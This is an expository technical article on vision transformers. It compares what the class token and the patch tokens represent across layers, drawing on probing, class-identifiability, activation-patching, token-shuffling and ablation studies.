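# What the class token in vision transformers represents, compared with patch tokens

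## How a vision transformer handles its class token and its patch tokens

A vision transformer is a neural network that divides an image into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes all the vectors together through a stack of layers. Most vision transformers also process one extra vector, the class token or [CLS], which does not correspond to any part of the image. The vectors at the patch positions are called patch tokens, or sometimes spatial tokens or image tokens. Many models compute their output from the class token's final state alone, and papers often describe that state as a summary of the image. Whether that description is right depends on what "summary" means, and part of the answer follows from how the network works, without any experiment.

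Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. They borrowed the class token from BERT, a text model that puts a learned classification vector at the start of its input. They did this to stay as close as possible to the transformer that already worked for text, not for any reason specific to images.

### Fifty vectors

The numbers below are for the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which outputs a single vector. Training makes the vectors of a matching image and text point in similar directions and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. In zero-shot classification, a user can then classify an image without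 further training by finding the class name whose text vector is closest to the image vector. In the model's name, B stands for the Base size and 32 for the width of a patch in pixels.

The network divides a 224 by 224 pixel input image into a 7 by 7 grid of 49 patches. Each patch contains 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a vector of 768 numbers. The network then adds a learned position vector that marks the patch's place in the grid. It puts the class token in front of the 49 patch tokens. The class token is also a vector of 768 numbers, but its values are fixed after training and it has its own position vector. Unlike the original design, CLIP also normalises the vectors before the first layer, but the class token is still the same for every image because the normalisation is fixed too.

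Patch tokens therefore differ between images from the start, and each holds information only about the colours and edges of its own square. The class token starts as the same vector for every image, so it initially holds no information about any of them. Each image has 49 patch tokens and one class token, so if a researcher pools all tokens into one dataset, 98 per cent of the vectors in it are patch tokens.

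### What one layer does

Twelve layers follow, and each has two parts: self-attention and a small feed-forward network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Neither part overwrites a token. Each computes an update, which the network adds to the vector already there. For a token with vector x, in a sequence X of fifty such vectors, one layer computes

x′ = x + Attention(LayerNorm(X)), then x″ = x′ + MLP(LayerNorm(x′)),

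where the attention term means the attention output at that token's position. The running vector at each position, to which every part of every layer adds its output, is the residual stream.

LayerNorm rescales each token separately. It subtracts the mean of the token's 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then multiplies and shifts each dimension by learned amounts. The class token and the patch tokens share those learned amounts and all the other weights in the layer, so the layer can treat the class token differently only because its vector is different. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, point out that this sharing is odd, given how different the roles of the two kinds of token are.

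Information moves between positions only in self-attention. Each layer of this model has twelve attention heads that work in parallel. Within a head, every token yields three shorter vectors of 64 numbers, called its query, its key and its value. The head takes the dot product of a token's query with all fifty keys, divides each result by 8 (the square root of 64), and converts the fifty results into positive weights that sum to one. The token's output from that head is the sum of the fifty values, each multiplied by its weight. The layer joins the outputs of the twelve heads and maps them back into the residual stream. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the attention weights, which determine where information moves (for instance, from a patch that shows an apple to the class token), and the matrices that produce the values and write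 them out, which determine what information moves (for instance, redness).

The MLP processes each token separately. In the Base size, it expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a non-linear function and reduces the result back to 768. It can transform the information already in the class token but cannot bring in information from the patch tokens.

The class token starts as the same fixed vector for every image, so its query in the first layer is also the same. The patches' keys and values vary between images, so the weighted sum varies too, and it gives the class token its first image content, a mixture of local colours, textures and positions. Patch tokens also attend to the class token. From the second layer on, they can get content from elsewhere in the image through it, as well as directly from one another.

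For that reason, a patch token in a late layer does not necessarily record what is in its patch. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image attention heads attend on average. Some heads already attended to most of the image in the lowest layers, and most heads attended widely in the second half of the network.

Because every part of every layer adds to the residual stream, the final class token is an exact sum of 25 terms: its starting vector, twelve attention outputs and twelve MLP outputs. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used the same decomposition on three other CLIP models to find out which terms matter. They replaced chosen terms with their average over the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, which removed whatever was specific to one image.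 Replacing all the MLP terms in a ViT-L/14, a model with 24 layers, lowered zero-shot accuracy only from 75.25 to 74.12 per cent. Replacing all the attention terms except the last four also had little effect, but replacing those last four reduced accuracy drastically.

The test measures only direct contributions to the sum. An early layer or an MLP can still matter through its effect on later layers, because the late attention layers use patch tokens that all the earlier components helped produce.

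### From tokens to an answer

The readout is the rule that turns the final tokens into an image-level output. CLIP normalises the final class token and multiplies it by a learned matrix, which gives the 512 numbers that it compares with a text vector. The original vision transformer also uses only the final class token, which it feeds to a small classifier. Neither model uses the patch tokens that the last layer outputs. In that layer, the class token attends to the patch tokens from the previous layer.

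A vision transformer does not need a class token. It can instead classify an image from the average of its patch tokens. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues first tried averaging, it performed very badly, but they traced the whole difference to the learning rate, the step size of training. With a suitable rate for each, the two methods classified about equally well.

Researchers who probe DINOv2 and DINOv3, two models that learned from images without labels, often join the class token to the average of the patch tokens. Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues (2026) do this in *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token*, using the DINOv3 probing protocol. For a Base-size model, the linear classifier then receives 1,536 numbers instead of 768. A good score does not show which half supplied the answer, so it is weak evidence about the class token.

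SigLIP 2, an image-text model (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), has no class token. Instead, an attention pool at the end of the network combines the final patch tokens into one vector. This resembles the class token's last attention step, but the pooled vector does not exist until the layers have finished, so no patch token can draw on it. Results about SigLIP 2's pooled vector therefore do not carry over to class tokens without further argument.

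### Where the training losses fall

The readout determines which tokens the model uses to produce its answer. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss that applies to particular vectors, so the training objective determines which tokens are directly trained to hold information.

| Training objective | Loss on an image-level vector | Loss on individual patch tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised classification (original vision transformer) | Yes, through the class token | No |
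| CLIP | Yes, through the class token | No |
| DINO | Yes, through the class token | No |
| Masked image modelling | No | Yes |
| iBOT, DINOv2, DINOv3 | Yes, through the class token | Yes |
| SigLIP 2 | Yes, through the attention pool | Yes |

Supervised training, CLIP and DINO all apply their losses to image-level outputs and set no target for any single patch. In supervised training, the loss compares the predicted class with a human label. CLIP's loss penalises the model for failing to match each image vector to its own text, and each text to its own image, within a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs. DINO uses self-distillation, in which a student network learns to match the image-level output of a teacher network that receives a different view of the same picture. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.

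Masked image modelling does the reverse, setting targets for the patch tokens rather than the class token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried an early form of it. They corrupted half of the patch embeddings and trained the network to predict the average colour of each corrupted patch from the token at its position. They gave the class token a target only when they fine-tuned the model on labels. A ViT-B/16 trained this way reached 79.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, 2 points better than training from scratch and 4 points worse than supervised pre-training.

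iBOT, DINOv2 and DINOv3 combine the two approaches, as Marouani and colleagues note, with separate losses for the class token and the patches. SigLIP 2 has a comparable mixture. Its image-text loss falls on the pooled vector, and a decoder that learns to write captions and locate objects works from the patch tokens before pooling. For the last fifth of training, Tschannen and colleagues add self-distillation on the pooled vector and masked prediction on the patches.

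Training can shape a token that has no loss of its own. In CLIP, the loss affects the patch tokens of the first eleven layers indirectly, because later class-token states depend on them, and training makes those patches useful sources of information for the class token. No loss depends on the 49 patch tokens that leave layer twelve, the last layer. They are a by-product of weights that training tuned for other purposes. Comparing them with the final class token, which training optimised, is therefore less fair than making the same comparison in DINOv2, where both kinds of token have targets.

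### Four claims in one sentence

"The class token summarises the image" can mean at least four things, and a model can satisfy one of them without the others.

In the weakest sense, the class token represents what a picture shows if a simple classifier can recover that content from the token. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe, a linear classifier that they train on the network's activations while the network itself stays frozen. At the input, a probe can do no better than guess the most common label, because the class token is the same vector for every image. At later layers, researchers have to test whether the content is decodable and compare the class token with the patch tokens, which may hold the same content.

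Showing that the network uses information in the class token takes more than showing that a probe can find it. In CLIP, the readout matrix maps the normalised class token from 768 numbers to 512, so it must discard at least 256 dimensions. A probe could find information in those dimensions with high accuracy, even though the model's output would not depend on it. The difference between what a probe can find and what the network uses may be larger in the middle layers, because content in the class token at layer six may not affect anything that follows. To establish use, researchers have to intervene. In activation patching, for instance, they replace an activation with the one from another image and check whether the output changes to match.

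Others mean that the class token is assembled from the patches. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, call this the patch integration assumption, under which the final class token is an average of the final patch features, weighted by attention. Many researchers rely on it when they use an attention map to explain a model's output. The update rule shows that the assumption cannot hold exactly. The weighted sum also includes the class token's own value and, in some models, those of register tokens (extra learned vectors with no output role). The residual connection then adds back the class token's state from before the update, and an MLP alters the result. The equations don't show whether these departures are negligible or dominant in practice.

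The last reading concerns how the tokens encode information. Two tokens can both represent that a picture contains a dog, but along different directions in the 768-dimensional space. A probe trained on patch tokens would then fail on class tokens even though the information is there. Shared weights in every layer make a common encoding more likely, while the different starting vectors and losses make separate encodings more likely. Researchers can measure the angles between the two kinds of vector. They can also train sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each vector from a few entries in a large learned dictionary, and compare the entries used for each kind of token. A difference in encoding would not by itself show that the class token holds more or less information about the image than the patch tokens do.

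## What can be decoded from the class token and from the patches, layer by layer

Decodability is the easiest of the four claims to test, but the result depends on the decoding method and on whether the patch input is a single token, the plain average of all patch tokens or a weighted average of them. These three inputs can give quite different scores for the same network.

### Two ways of reading a token

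A linear probe has one weight vector w and one offset b for each class. For a token x, it computes the score

s_c = w_c · x + b_c

for every class c and predicts the class with the highest score. Researchers fit the weights on labelled images, then measure accuracy on other images. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and tokens of 768 numbers, the probe has 769,000 adjustable numbers of its own. Each layer and each kind of token gets a new probe, so the category can lie along any directions in the space and the probe can still find it.

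Class identifiability needs no training. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, took the final classifier of a supervised vision transformer, which normally receives only the last state of the class token, and applied it to every token at every layer. The classifier is a matrix E with one row per class, so the product E · x gives one score per class. If k is the number of classes that score higher than the correct one, and |C| is the number of classes, the token's class identifiability is

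r = 1 − k / |C|.

Suppose a picture shows a zebra and 49 of the 1,000 classes score higher than "zebra" for some token. Then r = 1 − 49/1,000 = 0.951, but the token counts as a failure under top-1 accuracy, which considers only first place. Random rankings would average about 0.5, so 0.951 is well above chance. Still, a set of tokens could average 0.95 without ranking the correct class first for any image. Vilas and colleagues therefore also need their stricter measure, the identifiability rate, which is the share of tokens with a score of exactly 1, or in effect top-1 accuracy computed over tokens.

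A probe can pick up content that the model's own classifier would not respond to, while identifiability can miss content that is present, because an early layer may encode the category along directions that the final classifier does not use. In some inner layers of a ViT-B/32, probes recovered the class more accurately than the model's classifier did. Identifiability also requires a classifier trained on labels, so researchers cannot apply it directly to a model such as DINO.

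### The category in single patch tokens

Vilas and colleagues measured seven supervised models, mostly variants of the original 2020 design. They used five validation images per class from ImageNet-S, a subset of ImageNet with object outlines. The first column of numbers below gives the identifiability rate of the patch tokens output by the last layer.

| Model | What distinguishes it | Patch tokens that rank the correct class first (%) | Images with at least one such patch (%) | Accuracy of the model (%) |
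|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 12 layers, 32-pixel patches | 60.73 | 95.58 | 81.71 |
| ViT-B/16 | 12 layers, 16-pixel patches | 67.04 | 97.45 | 85.69 |
| ViT-L/16 | 24 layers, 16-pixel patches | 72.58 | 97.12 | 86.00 |
| MIIL | Cleaner labels in pre-training | 78.52 | 95.52 | 86.26 |
| Refinement | Extra module aligns all tokens with the classes | 79.64 | 96.26 | 84.97 |
| CIFAR100 | Fine-tuned on 100 classes | 90.35 | – | – |
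| GAP | Classifies from the average patch, not a class token | 52.09 | 98.53 | 84.13 |

In an ordinary supervised model, the classifier never receives a patch token during training. Yet in the ViT-B/32 it ranks the correct class first for about 61 per cent of patch tokens, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing among 1,000 classes. A plausible reason is that both kinds of token share weights, so an update that moves the class token towards the right row of E can also move a patch token towards it. The CIFAR100 figure is the highest partly because that model has only 100 classes to rank.

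GAP has the lowest figure, even though it is the only model that classifies from its final patches. Its training loss is computed on the average of those patches, and the average can give the right class even when nearly half of the individual patches rank another class first. Single-patch scores can therefore understate the information the patches contain collectively.

For each model, the share of images with at least one correct patch is 9 to 14 points higher than the model's accuracy. Vilas and colleagues conclude that patches retain the correct class even in some images that the model misclassifies. But the test is generous, because a ViT-B/16 has 196 patches per image and so 196 chances to be right. The test also gives no way to tell which patch to trust.

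In every variant, mean identifiability rose with depth for both class tokens and patch tokens. Patch tokens varied more, and some of the variation followed the object outlines. The correct class ranked higher, and did so in earlier layers, for tokens from patches that show the object than for tokens from the background. The gap had narrowed by the last layer of the ViT-B/32, where the correct class ranked first for 71.91 per cent of object tokens and 56.24 per cent of background tokens.

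Background tokens could have copied the category from object tokens through attention, or the background itself could suggest the class, as water suggests a boat. To separate these explanations, Vilas and colleagues removed either the object or the background patches from the input and measured the remaining tokens. Without the background, the rate for object tokens fell to 44.70 per cent. Without the object, the rate for background tokens fell to 38.68 per cent, still hundreds of times chance. Both explanations therefore seem partly right. This also means that a patch token in a late layer can reveal "boat" when there is no boat in its patch or anywhere in the input.

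Two further tests on the ViT-B/32 restricted which tokens the patches could attend to. Setting the attention between different patches to zero reduced the identifiability rate from 60.73 to 0.12 per cent, which is about chance. Stopping patches from attending to the class token did not change the rate. Patches therefore need information from other patches, but not from the class token, to represent the category.

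The first cut leaves the network in a condition that never occurred in training, so part of the collapse may reflect general damage and not just the loss of context. The second result is easier to interpret because the patches kept working normally. It counts against the idea that the category can be decoded from late patches only because they receive the class token's summary.

Vilas and colleagues also asked which components produce this content. They applied the classifier to the input and output of each attention and MLP part, and counted the tokens that scored higher for the correct class at the output than at the input. Attention raised the score more often than chance in at least some layers, and generally more often for class tokens than for patches. The MLPs did so mainly in the layers just before the last. This fits a model that classifies from the class token, because the last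 MLP changes the patches too late for the class token to use them. The MLP one layer earlier is the last whose changes to the patches can affect the output. In GAP, where the classifier uses the final patches, the MLPs influenced the tokens' predictions most in the last layer.

### The class token against the average patch

In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) compared class and patch tokens by fitting linear probes at every layer of a CLIP ViT-L/14 and testing them on ImageNet. Each probe received a single vector, either the class token or the average of the patch tokens they call normal. This average left out high-norm tokens, which have abnormally long vectors, and the tokens that take over their role if the high-norm ones are removed.

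In the middle layers, the class token scored below the average normal patch, and it overtook the patches only in the last layers. Gandelsman and colleagues found a consistent result in a CLIP model of the same size, where the last four attention layers supplied most of what mattered in the final class token. For much of this model's depth, then, the category is easier to decode from the patches than from the class token, which acts as a summary only near the end.

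The comparison is fair in that both vectors have the same length and both probes have the same number of weights, but it favours the patches because averaging about 250 tokens cancels much of what is peculiar to each. Leaving out the atypical tokens probably helps further. The result does not show that a typical single patch holds more information about the category than the class token does.

In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) had earlier used clustering instead of probes to follow both kinds of token through the layers of six ViT-B/16 models, each trained in a different way. At each layer, they sorted the class tokens of 5,000 images from 50 ImageNet classes into 50 clusters without using the labels, then computed the clusters' purity, which is the share of images that belong to the most common class in their cluster. They repeated the procedure with the average of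 each image's patch tokens.

The purity of the class tokens increased with depth in every model except BEiT, a masked-image model whose last layers must predict the hidden patches. In the fully supervised model, the average patch's purity rose earlier than the class token's. In the other five, the two were comparable through layer seven, but the patches had lower purity in the final layers.

For CLIP, this clustering result differs from the later probe result, in which patches led in the middle layers. The models differ in size, and Walmer and colleagues did not exclude high-norm tokens from their average. The measures also differ, because clustering finds the category only if it dominates the distances between vectors, whereas a probe can find it along a few directions that contribute little to those distances. Patches in the middle layers may therefore encode the category without clustering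 by it. In both studies, the class token leads at the end of the network.

Local information in the patches peaks before the last layer. When Walmer and colleagues averaged only the tokens that covered one object, or one part of an object, purity with respect to those labels peaked around layers nine to eleven of twelve, and earlier in BEiT. They also tested whether a patch token could locate the same point, such as an animal's ear, in a second picture. The eighth layer was best for this in CLIP, and the ninth in the supervised model and DINO. The last layer was best for classification from the class token in all three. Together with the identifiability results, these findings suggest that patches in the last layers of a supervised model still gain information about what kind of picture they come from while losing information about what is at their own position.

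### How training changes the comparison

In CLIP and in every supervised model above except GAP, the loss falls on the class token. Przewięźlikowski, Balestriero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond [cls]*, compared models with and without such a loss. They fitted ImageNet probes to the final class token, to the plain average of the patches and to a weighted average. For the weighted average, a linear function t assigns each patch token z_i a score, and the patch receives the weight

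exp(t(z_i)) / Σ_j exp(t(z_j)).

Training fits t together with the probe. In a Base-size model, this adds only 769 parameters to the probe's 769,000 and leaves the patch tokens unchanged. If the weighted average predicts the category better than the class token does, the patches must contain information about the category that a linear probe can't read from the class token.

| Base-size model | Where the training loss falls | Average patch (%) | Class token (%) | Weighted patches (%) |
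|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | Class token | 71.1 | 76.6 | 75.2 |
| MoCo-v3 | Class token | 71.1 | 75.1 | 75.1 |
| iBOT | Class token and patches | 75.0 | 77.8 | 77.9 |
| DINOv2 | Class token and patches | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.5 |
| MAE | Masked patches | 65.8 | 67.8 | 71.6 |
| SimMIM | Masked patches | 54.3 | 51.5 | 62.8 |
| MAE, fine-tuned on labels | Class token | 76.6 | 80.0 | 79.1 |

MoCo-v3, like DINO, learns from different views of the same image, while MAE and SimMIM are masked-image models. The rows differ in both training data and method (DINOv2 was trained on a different set of images), so the useful comparisons are within each row. The SimMIM tokens come from the eighth layer, as its developers recommend.

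The class token beats the plain average of the patches in every row but one, including MAE, which never trains it for any purpose. Against the weighted average, the class token still leads by 1.4 points in DINO, but the patches lead by 3.8 points in MAE and 11.3 in SimMIM. In iBOT and DINOv2, which also train the patches, the patches lead by at most 0.3 points, too small a difference to mean much. Much of the class token's advantage over the plain average in DINOv2 therefore comes from how it combines the patches rather than from category information that they lack.

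The choice of decoder affects accuracy here too. Walmer and colleagues classified ImageNet images by comparing each image's final class token with its twenty nearest neighbours from the training set. DINO scored 76.06 per cent, almost the same as with a linear probe. MAE scored 45.19 per cent, against 67.8 with the probe. MAE's class token holds a good deal of information about the category, but two images of the same class do not necessarily have similar class tokens.

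Przewięźlikowski and colleagues traced the weakness of MAE's class token to how it distributes its attention. The token gives roughly 40 to 50 per cent of its attention to itself and spreads the rest almost evenly over the patches. They measured this spread by entropy, which reaches a maximum of 5.28 when all 196 patches receive equal attention. Averaged over layers, the entropy was 5.03 for MAE and 4.70 for DINO, equivalent to attending equally to about 153 and 110 patches. The difference was larger in the deeper layers, where DINO's class token becomes more selective.

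Fine-tuning on labels helps to separate the two suspected causes. It lowered the entropy to about the level of the other models and raised the class token's score from 67.8 to 80.0 per cent. It also increased the class token's attention to itself, so this attention is unlikely to be the main fault. However, fine-tuning changes every weight in the network, so more selective attention may be only one of several reasons for the improvement.

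In a more direct experiment, Przewięźlikowski and colleagues kept MAE's patch tokens fixed and changed only the weights used to average them. Weights from MAE's own final class-token attention gave 67.8 per cent accuracy, the same as the class token itself. Weights from DINO's class token on the same images raised accuracy to 70.9 per cent, close to the 71.6 per cent reached with weights learned for the task. Weights from the most selective of MAE's own attention heads gave only 66.3 per cent. Selectivity helps when it picks the right patches, and MAE has no training signal that directs its class token's attention to them.

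### Content other than the object category

Walmer and colleagues also used class tokens to search a collection of photographs for pictures of the same Oxford landmark. They scored the results by mean average precision, which equals 1 when every correct picture ranks above every incorrect one. The fully supervised model reached 0.45, CLIP 0.40, DINO 0.37 and MAE 0.15, while random vectors scored 0.02. ImageNet's labels do not distinguish one Oxford college from another, so the supervised class token holds more information than its training task required. Some of its score may still come from ordinary category information, since recognizing a dome or a spire narrows the search.

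In masked models, the class token trails the patches by more on fine-grained classification than on ImageNet. Przewięźlikowski and colleagues probed the same Base-size MAE network on bird species and got 45.8 per cent accuracy from the class token and 65.9 from a learned weighting of the patches. For car models, the figures were 31.8 and 58.8. Both gaps are several times the 3.8 points on ImageNet. Telling two similar birds apart may depend on a few patches around the head or wing, and a class token that attends almost evenly to all patches dilutes the information in those few.

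The class token may also carry information about the kind of images a network was trained on. Zou, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the CLS Token for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, studied networks that learn from plentiful images in one domain and must then adapt to another from a handful of examples. Performance on the new domain consistently improved when they loaded the trained weights but left the class token's starting vector random. They attribute this to the class token absorbing information about the training domain, which they associate with the low spatial frequencies of images, meaning broad variations of light and colour, not fine edges.

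Following the same diagnosis, *CASP* (2026) adds a learned correction to the trained starting vector before the first layer, in order to cancel the old domain's influence:

x̃ = x + p,

where x is the starting vector and p is the correction, which training fits to the new task.

Both findings concern the class token's starting vector. This vector is the same for every image, but it can bias the first layer's query and, through it, everything the class token gathers later. The improvement with a random vector is evidence that the trained vector is tuned to the domain it was trained on. It is much weaker evidence that a probe could read an individual image's domain from the final class token, which would need a separate test.

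### Decodable content that the network may ignore

Every probe result in this comparison is open to the objection that the probe learns its own directions, which the network may not use. Vilas and colleagues therefore tested whether probe scores identify the patches on which a model's answer depends. They trained separate probes for each token position and layer of the ViT-B/32, with ten training images per class. They then removed patches in order of how well the probes could decode the class from them, and recorded the model's accuracy after each removal.

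The probe scores did not significantly predict which patches mattered. If they had, accuracy would have fallen quickly when the most decodable patches were removed first and slowly when the least decodable were removed first. A better ranking used the model's own classifier to estimate how much the class token would move towards the correct class if it attended more to a given patch. With that ranking, removing up to 60 per cent of the least important patches maintained or improved accuracy.

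The comparison was not quite fair, because the second ranking measures the class token's sensitivity to each patch and the probe ranking does not. A patch can also be easy to decode and still make no difference when removed, because its neighbours hold the same information. In that case the network would be using the information, but not that patch's copy of it. To distinguish redundant information from information the network ignores, an experimenter has to change what a token holds and see whether the network's prediction changes too.

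## When the network uses what the class token holds

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a network into another. Suppose a network that counts objects answers "two" for a picture of a square and a rectangle, and "one" for the same picture without the rectangle. If copying a single token's activation from the first run into the second changes the answer from "one" to "two", that token held information about the count, and the rest of the network used it.

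### Moving one token between two runs

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, ran this experiment on a ViT-B/32. They took a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned it to count from one to ten black shapes. Each shape was a square filling one patch or a rectangle filling three, so every patch was completely black or completely empty. They made 100 images for each count and kept a quarter for testing. By the end of training, the network counted the shapes correctly in every test image.

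To patch a token, the experimenter first runs the network on a source image and stores the tokens at every layer. The network then processes a target image up to layer l, where the experimenter overwrites the token at position i with the stored one:

h_target(l, i) ← h_source(l, i).

All other tokens keep their values from the target image, and the remaining layers run as usual. The network outputs ten scores, or logits, one for each count. Huang and Chang tracked the logit difference, which is the score for "two" minus the score for "one". A change from −6 to +4 would flip the answer, but even a change from −6 to −1 would show that the token matters. Repeating the procedure at each layer shows the depth at which a token influences the output.

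They patched in six ways:

| What they moved | Source image | Target image | Where the answer flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rectangle | Two objects | One object | Early layers |
| The empty patches where the rectangle had been | One object | Two objects | Early layers |
| The square, present in both images | Two objects | One object | Middle layers |
| The square, present in both images | One object | Two objects | Middle layers |
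| The class token | Two objects | One object | Final layers |
| The class token | One object | Two objects | Final layers |

The rectangle results are expected if early patch tokens mainly describe their own patches, since adding the rectangle's tokens adds an object and replacing them with empty ones removes it. The square result is more surprising. The square looks the same in both images, and moving it doesn't change how many objects the target shows, yet the network gave the source image's count. By the middle layers, the square's token must have picked up something about the rest of its image through attention, and later layers used it.

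### Decodable without effect, and the reverse

Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to read the count separately from the class token, patches that contain an object and background patches. No probe did well in the early layers. In the middle layers, accuracy for the class token rose sharply to above 90 per cent, but swapping the class token there did not flip the answer. Moving object patches in the middle layers did flip the answer, although their probe accuracy was still climbing. It passed 90 per cent only in the final layers, where moving them no longer had any effect.

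Part of this pattern follows from the architecture. If a network classifies from the class token alone, swapping that token after the last layer must transfer the source image's answer completely, and swapping patches there can't affect it. The experiment also shows how far back from the last layer this pattern extends. In one example with four objects, swapping patches had no effect on the answer from layer ten of twelve onwards.

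The probe may have scored poorly in the middle layers because it had to distinguish ten counts, while the patching test only measured whether the answer moved between two of them. A token that indicates "more than one object" but not how many would pass the patching test and still produce weak probe scores.

Tests with more objects support this explanation, because moving activations from the source image to the target raised the answer towards the source's count without reaching it. In one test, the source contained a rectangle and two squares, and the target contained only the rectangle. Moving the rectangle's activation at layers eight and nine raised the answer from one to two, but never to three. When the source had a rectangle and three squares, moving the activations of the rectangle and one square raised the answer to three at layers seven and eight, but only to two at layer nine,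 and left it at one from layer ten. Adding a second square's activation never produced the full count of four.

Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention in the middle layers is still moving information about the count from the object patches into the class token. Swapping the class token at that stage would then have little effect, because later layers keep writing the target image's count into it. By the final layers, this transfer is over and the class token alone determines the answer.

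The same pattern appeared in 20 pairs of images, but in only one trained network and on an unusual task. Counting requires a network to combine information from across the image, whereas a few patches may be enough to identify a dog.

### Shuffling class tokens between photographs

A larger but less formal test used natural images. *Lab Note*, an unreviewed blog post from January 2026, reports an experiment on five pretrained Base-size models: a supervised vision transformer, DeiT (a supervised model that also learned to imitate another network), BEiT, DINOv2 and CLIP. The author took ImageNet photographs in random batches of 128 and, at one chosen layer, shuffled the class tokens among the images in each batch. A random shuffle returns on average only one token per batch to its original image, so almost every image continued through the network with its own patches and another image's class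 token.

Linear probes on the unshuffled class tokens became gradually more accurate with depth in all five models. But shuffling the tokens affected the accuracy of the models' outputs only when it was done in the last layers. The author concludes that the information in early class tokens is "never actually used by the network". On this view, the network builds patch tokens that can supply the category to almost any class token that attends to them in the late layers, rather than accumulating the answer in the class token layer by layer.

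Two of the models needed an extra control because their outputs also depend on other tokens. DeiT averages the class token's prediction with that of a second special token, and the DINOv2 classifier receives the class token joined to the average patch token. The author therefore repeated the test with these other sources switched off. Shuffling at the last layer then reduced accuracy to chance, as expected if the shuffle works and the answer comes only from the class token.

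Shuffling never had much effect on CLIP, even at the last layer. The classifier in this experiment received the average of the final patch tokens, so it didn't use the class token for readout. The post says CLIP never uses its class token this way, but the model's standard image embedding comes from the final class token. Hugging Face's documentation page *CLIP* describes both this embedding and an optional classification version of the model, which puts a linear layer on the pooled patch tokens.

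The experiment therefore suggests that CLIP's patch tokens can do without the right class token, but it does not show that CLIP ignores its class token. The classifier's accuracy was also poor, and a probe on the final class token did better, as expected, because CLIP's loss does not train the final patch tokens. Vilas and colleagues stopped patch tokens from attending to the class token in a supervised model and also found that the patch tokens could do without it.

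### What an unchanged answer leaves open

The shuffling test can't support a claim as strong as "never used." *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on interpretability research in language models, matches kinds of evidence to the claims they justify. An intervention can show that changing a layer's activations changes the output under the conditions tested, but not that those activations are the only mechanism.

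The network may normally use what the class token holds even if the shuffle has no effect on accuracy. If the shuffle takes place after layer five, the class token still attends to the image's own intact patches in seven more layers, and it can recover the correct category from them. Unchanged accuracy therefore shows only that the network can do without the class token's earlier content while the patches are available. Probing the class token in the layers after the shuffle can help, because it shows how quickly the category returns.

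The residual connection makes the result more informative because it carries the wrong image's content forward along with each new update. The later updates have to outweigh that content for the answer to remain correct. Gandelsman and colleagues' result for CLIP's last attention layers supports the same conclusion.

Shuffling also preserves whatever the class tokens have in common. If the early layers turn the fixed starting vector into one whose queries find useful patches in later layers, another image's class token may work nearly as well. The test therefore measures only the effect of the part that differs from image to image, and an early class token could be necessary even if that part is not.

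Patching a single token can also miss information that is spread over many. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) shows this for vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. Patching only the last token, the usual method in text models, left 90 to 98 per cent of outputs unchanged. Patching the whole sequence flipped all but 16 to 40 per cent. Patching the text tokens alone flipped at most 2 per cent, so the influence came from the image tokens. The same kind of redundancy could hide the effect of patching a class token, although these models are not classifiers with a class token.

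### When the replacement itself does damage

Replacing a token can also make it seem more important than it is. If the replacement is unlike anything the network received in training, later layers may fail because the input is unfamiliar, regardless of what information was removed. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) measured this effect on register tokens in small versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3 in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*. They replaced the registers layer after layer and tested linear classifiers on the resulting class tokens.

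| Replacement for the registers | Accuracy, DINOv2 with registers (%) | Accuracy, DINOv3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 62.0 |
| Zeros | 48.4 | 25.4 |
| Average register values | 67.0 | 62.1 |
| Random noise with the usual mean and variance | 67.0 | 62.0 |
| Registers from other images | 67.8 | 62.0 |

Replacing the registers with zeros lowered performance by up to 36.6 points, but more realistic replacements made almost no difference. The classifiers needed only something that resembled a register, not the registers' information about the particular image.

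Shuffled class tokens are realistic by this standard because each one is a real class token from the same layer. Only its combination with another image's patches is new to the network. This mismatch is more likely to cause a false drop in accuracy than to hide a real one, so the objection barely weakens the lab note's finding for the early layers. It matters more for the last few layers, where the mismatch could cause some of the drop.

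Parodi and colleagues also replaced the class token with its average value, including after the last layer, and classification accuracy fell to 0.1 per cent, which is chance. The replacement after the last layer is enough to explain this, because it gave the classifier the same vector for every image. The result therefore doesn't show whether the network needs the class token's content in earlier layers.

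Their tests on patches are more useful. Segmentation, in which a classifier labels each patch with the object it shows, does not use the final class token, so setting the class token to zero can affect the score only through the patches. Doing so lowered the segmentation score of the small DINOv2 from 70.8 to 33.7 per cent. The score fell only from 71.3 to 70.7 in the version with registers, and did not change in DINOv3, which also has registers. The score for matching corresponding points in two pictures fell from 72.0 to 56.1 per cent without registers, but only from 69.1 to 68.3 with them.

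Patches in DINOv2 may therefore rely on the class token for information about the whole image, and registers may take over that role. If so, testing the class token's own prediction would not detect this use. But zeroing exaggerated the importance of registers. Parodi and colleagues report no segmentation scores with realistic replacements for the class token, so it's unclear how much of the fall from 70.8 to 33.7 comes from lost information and how much from the zeros.

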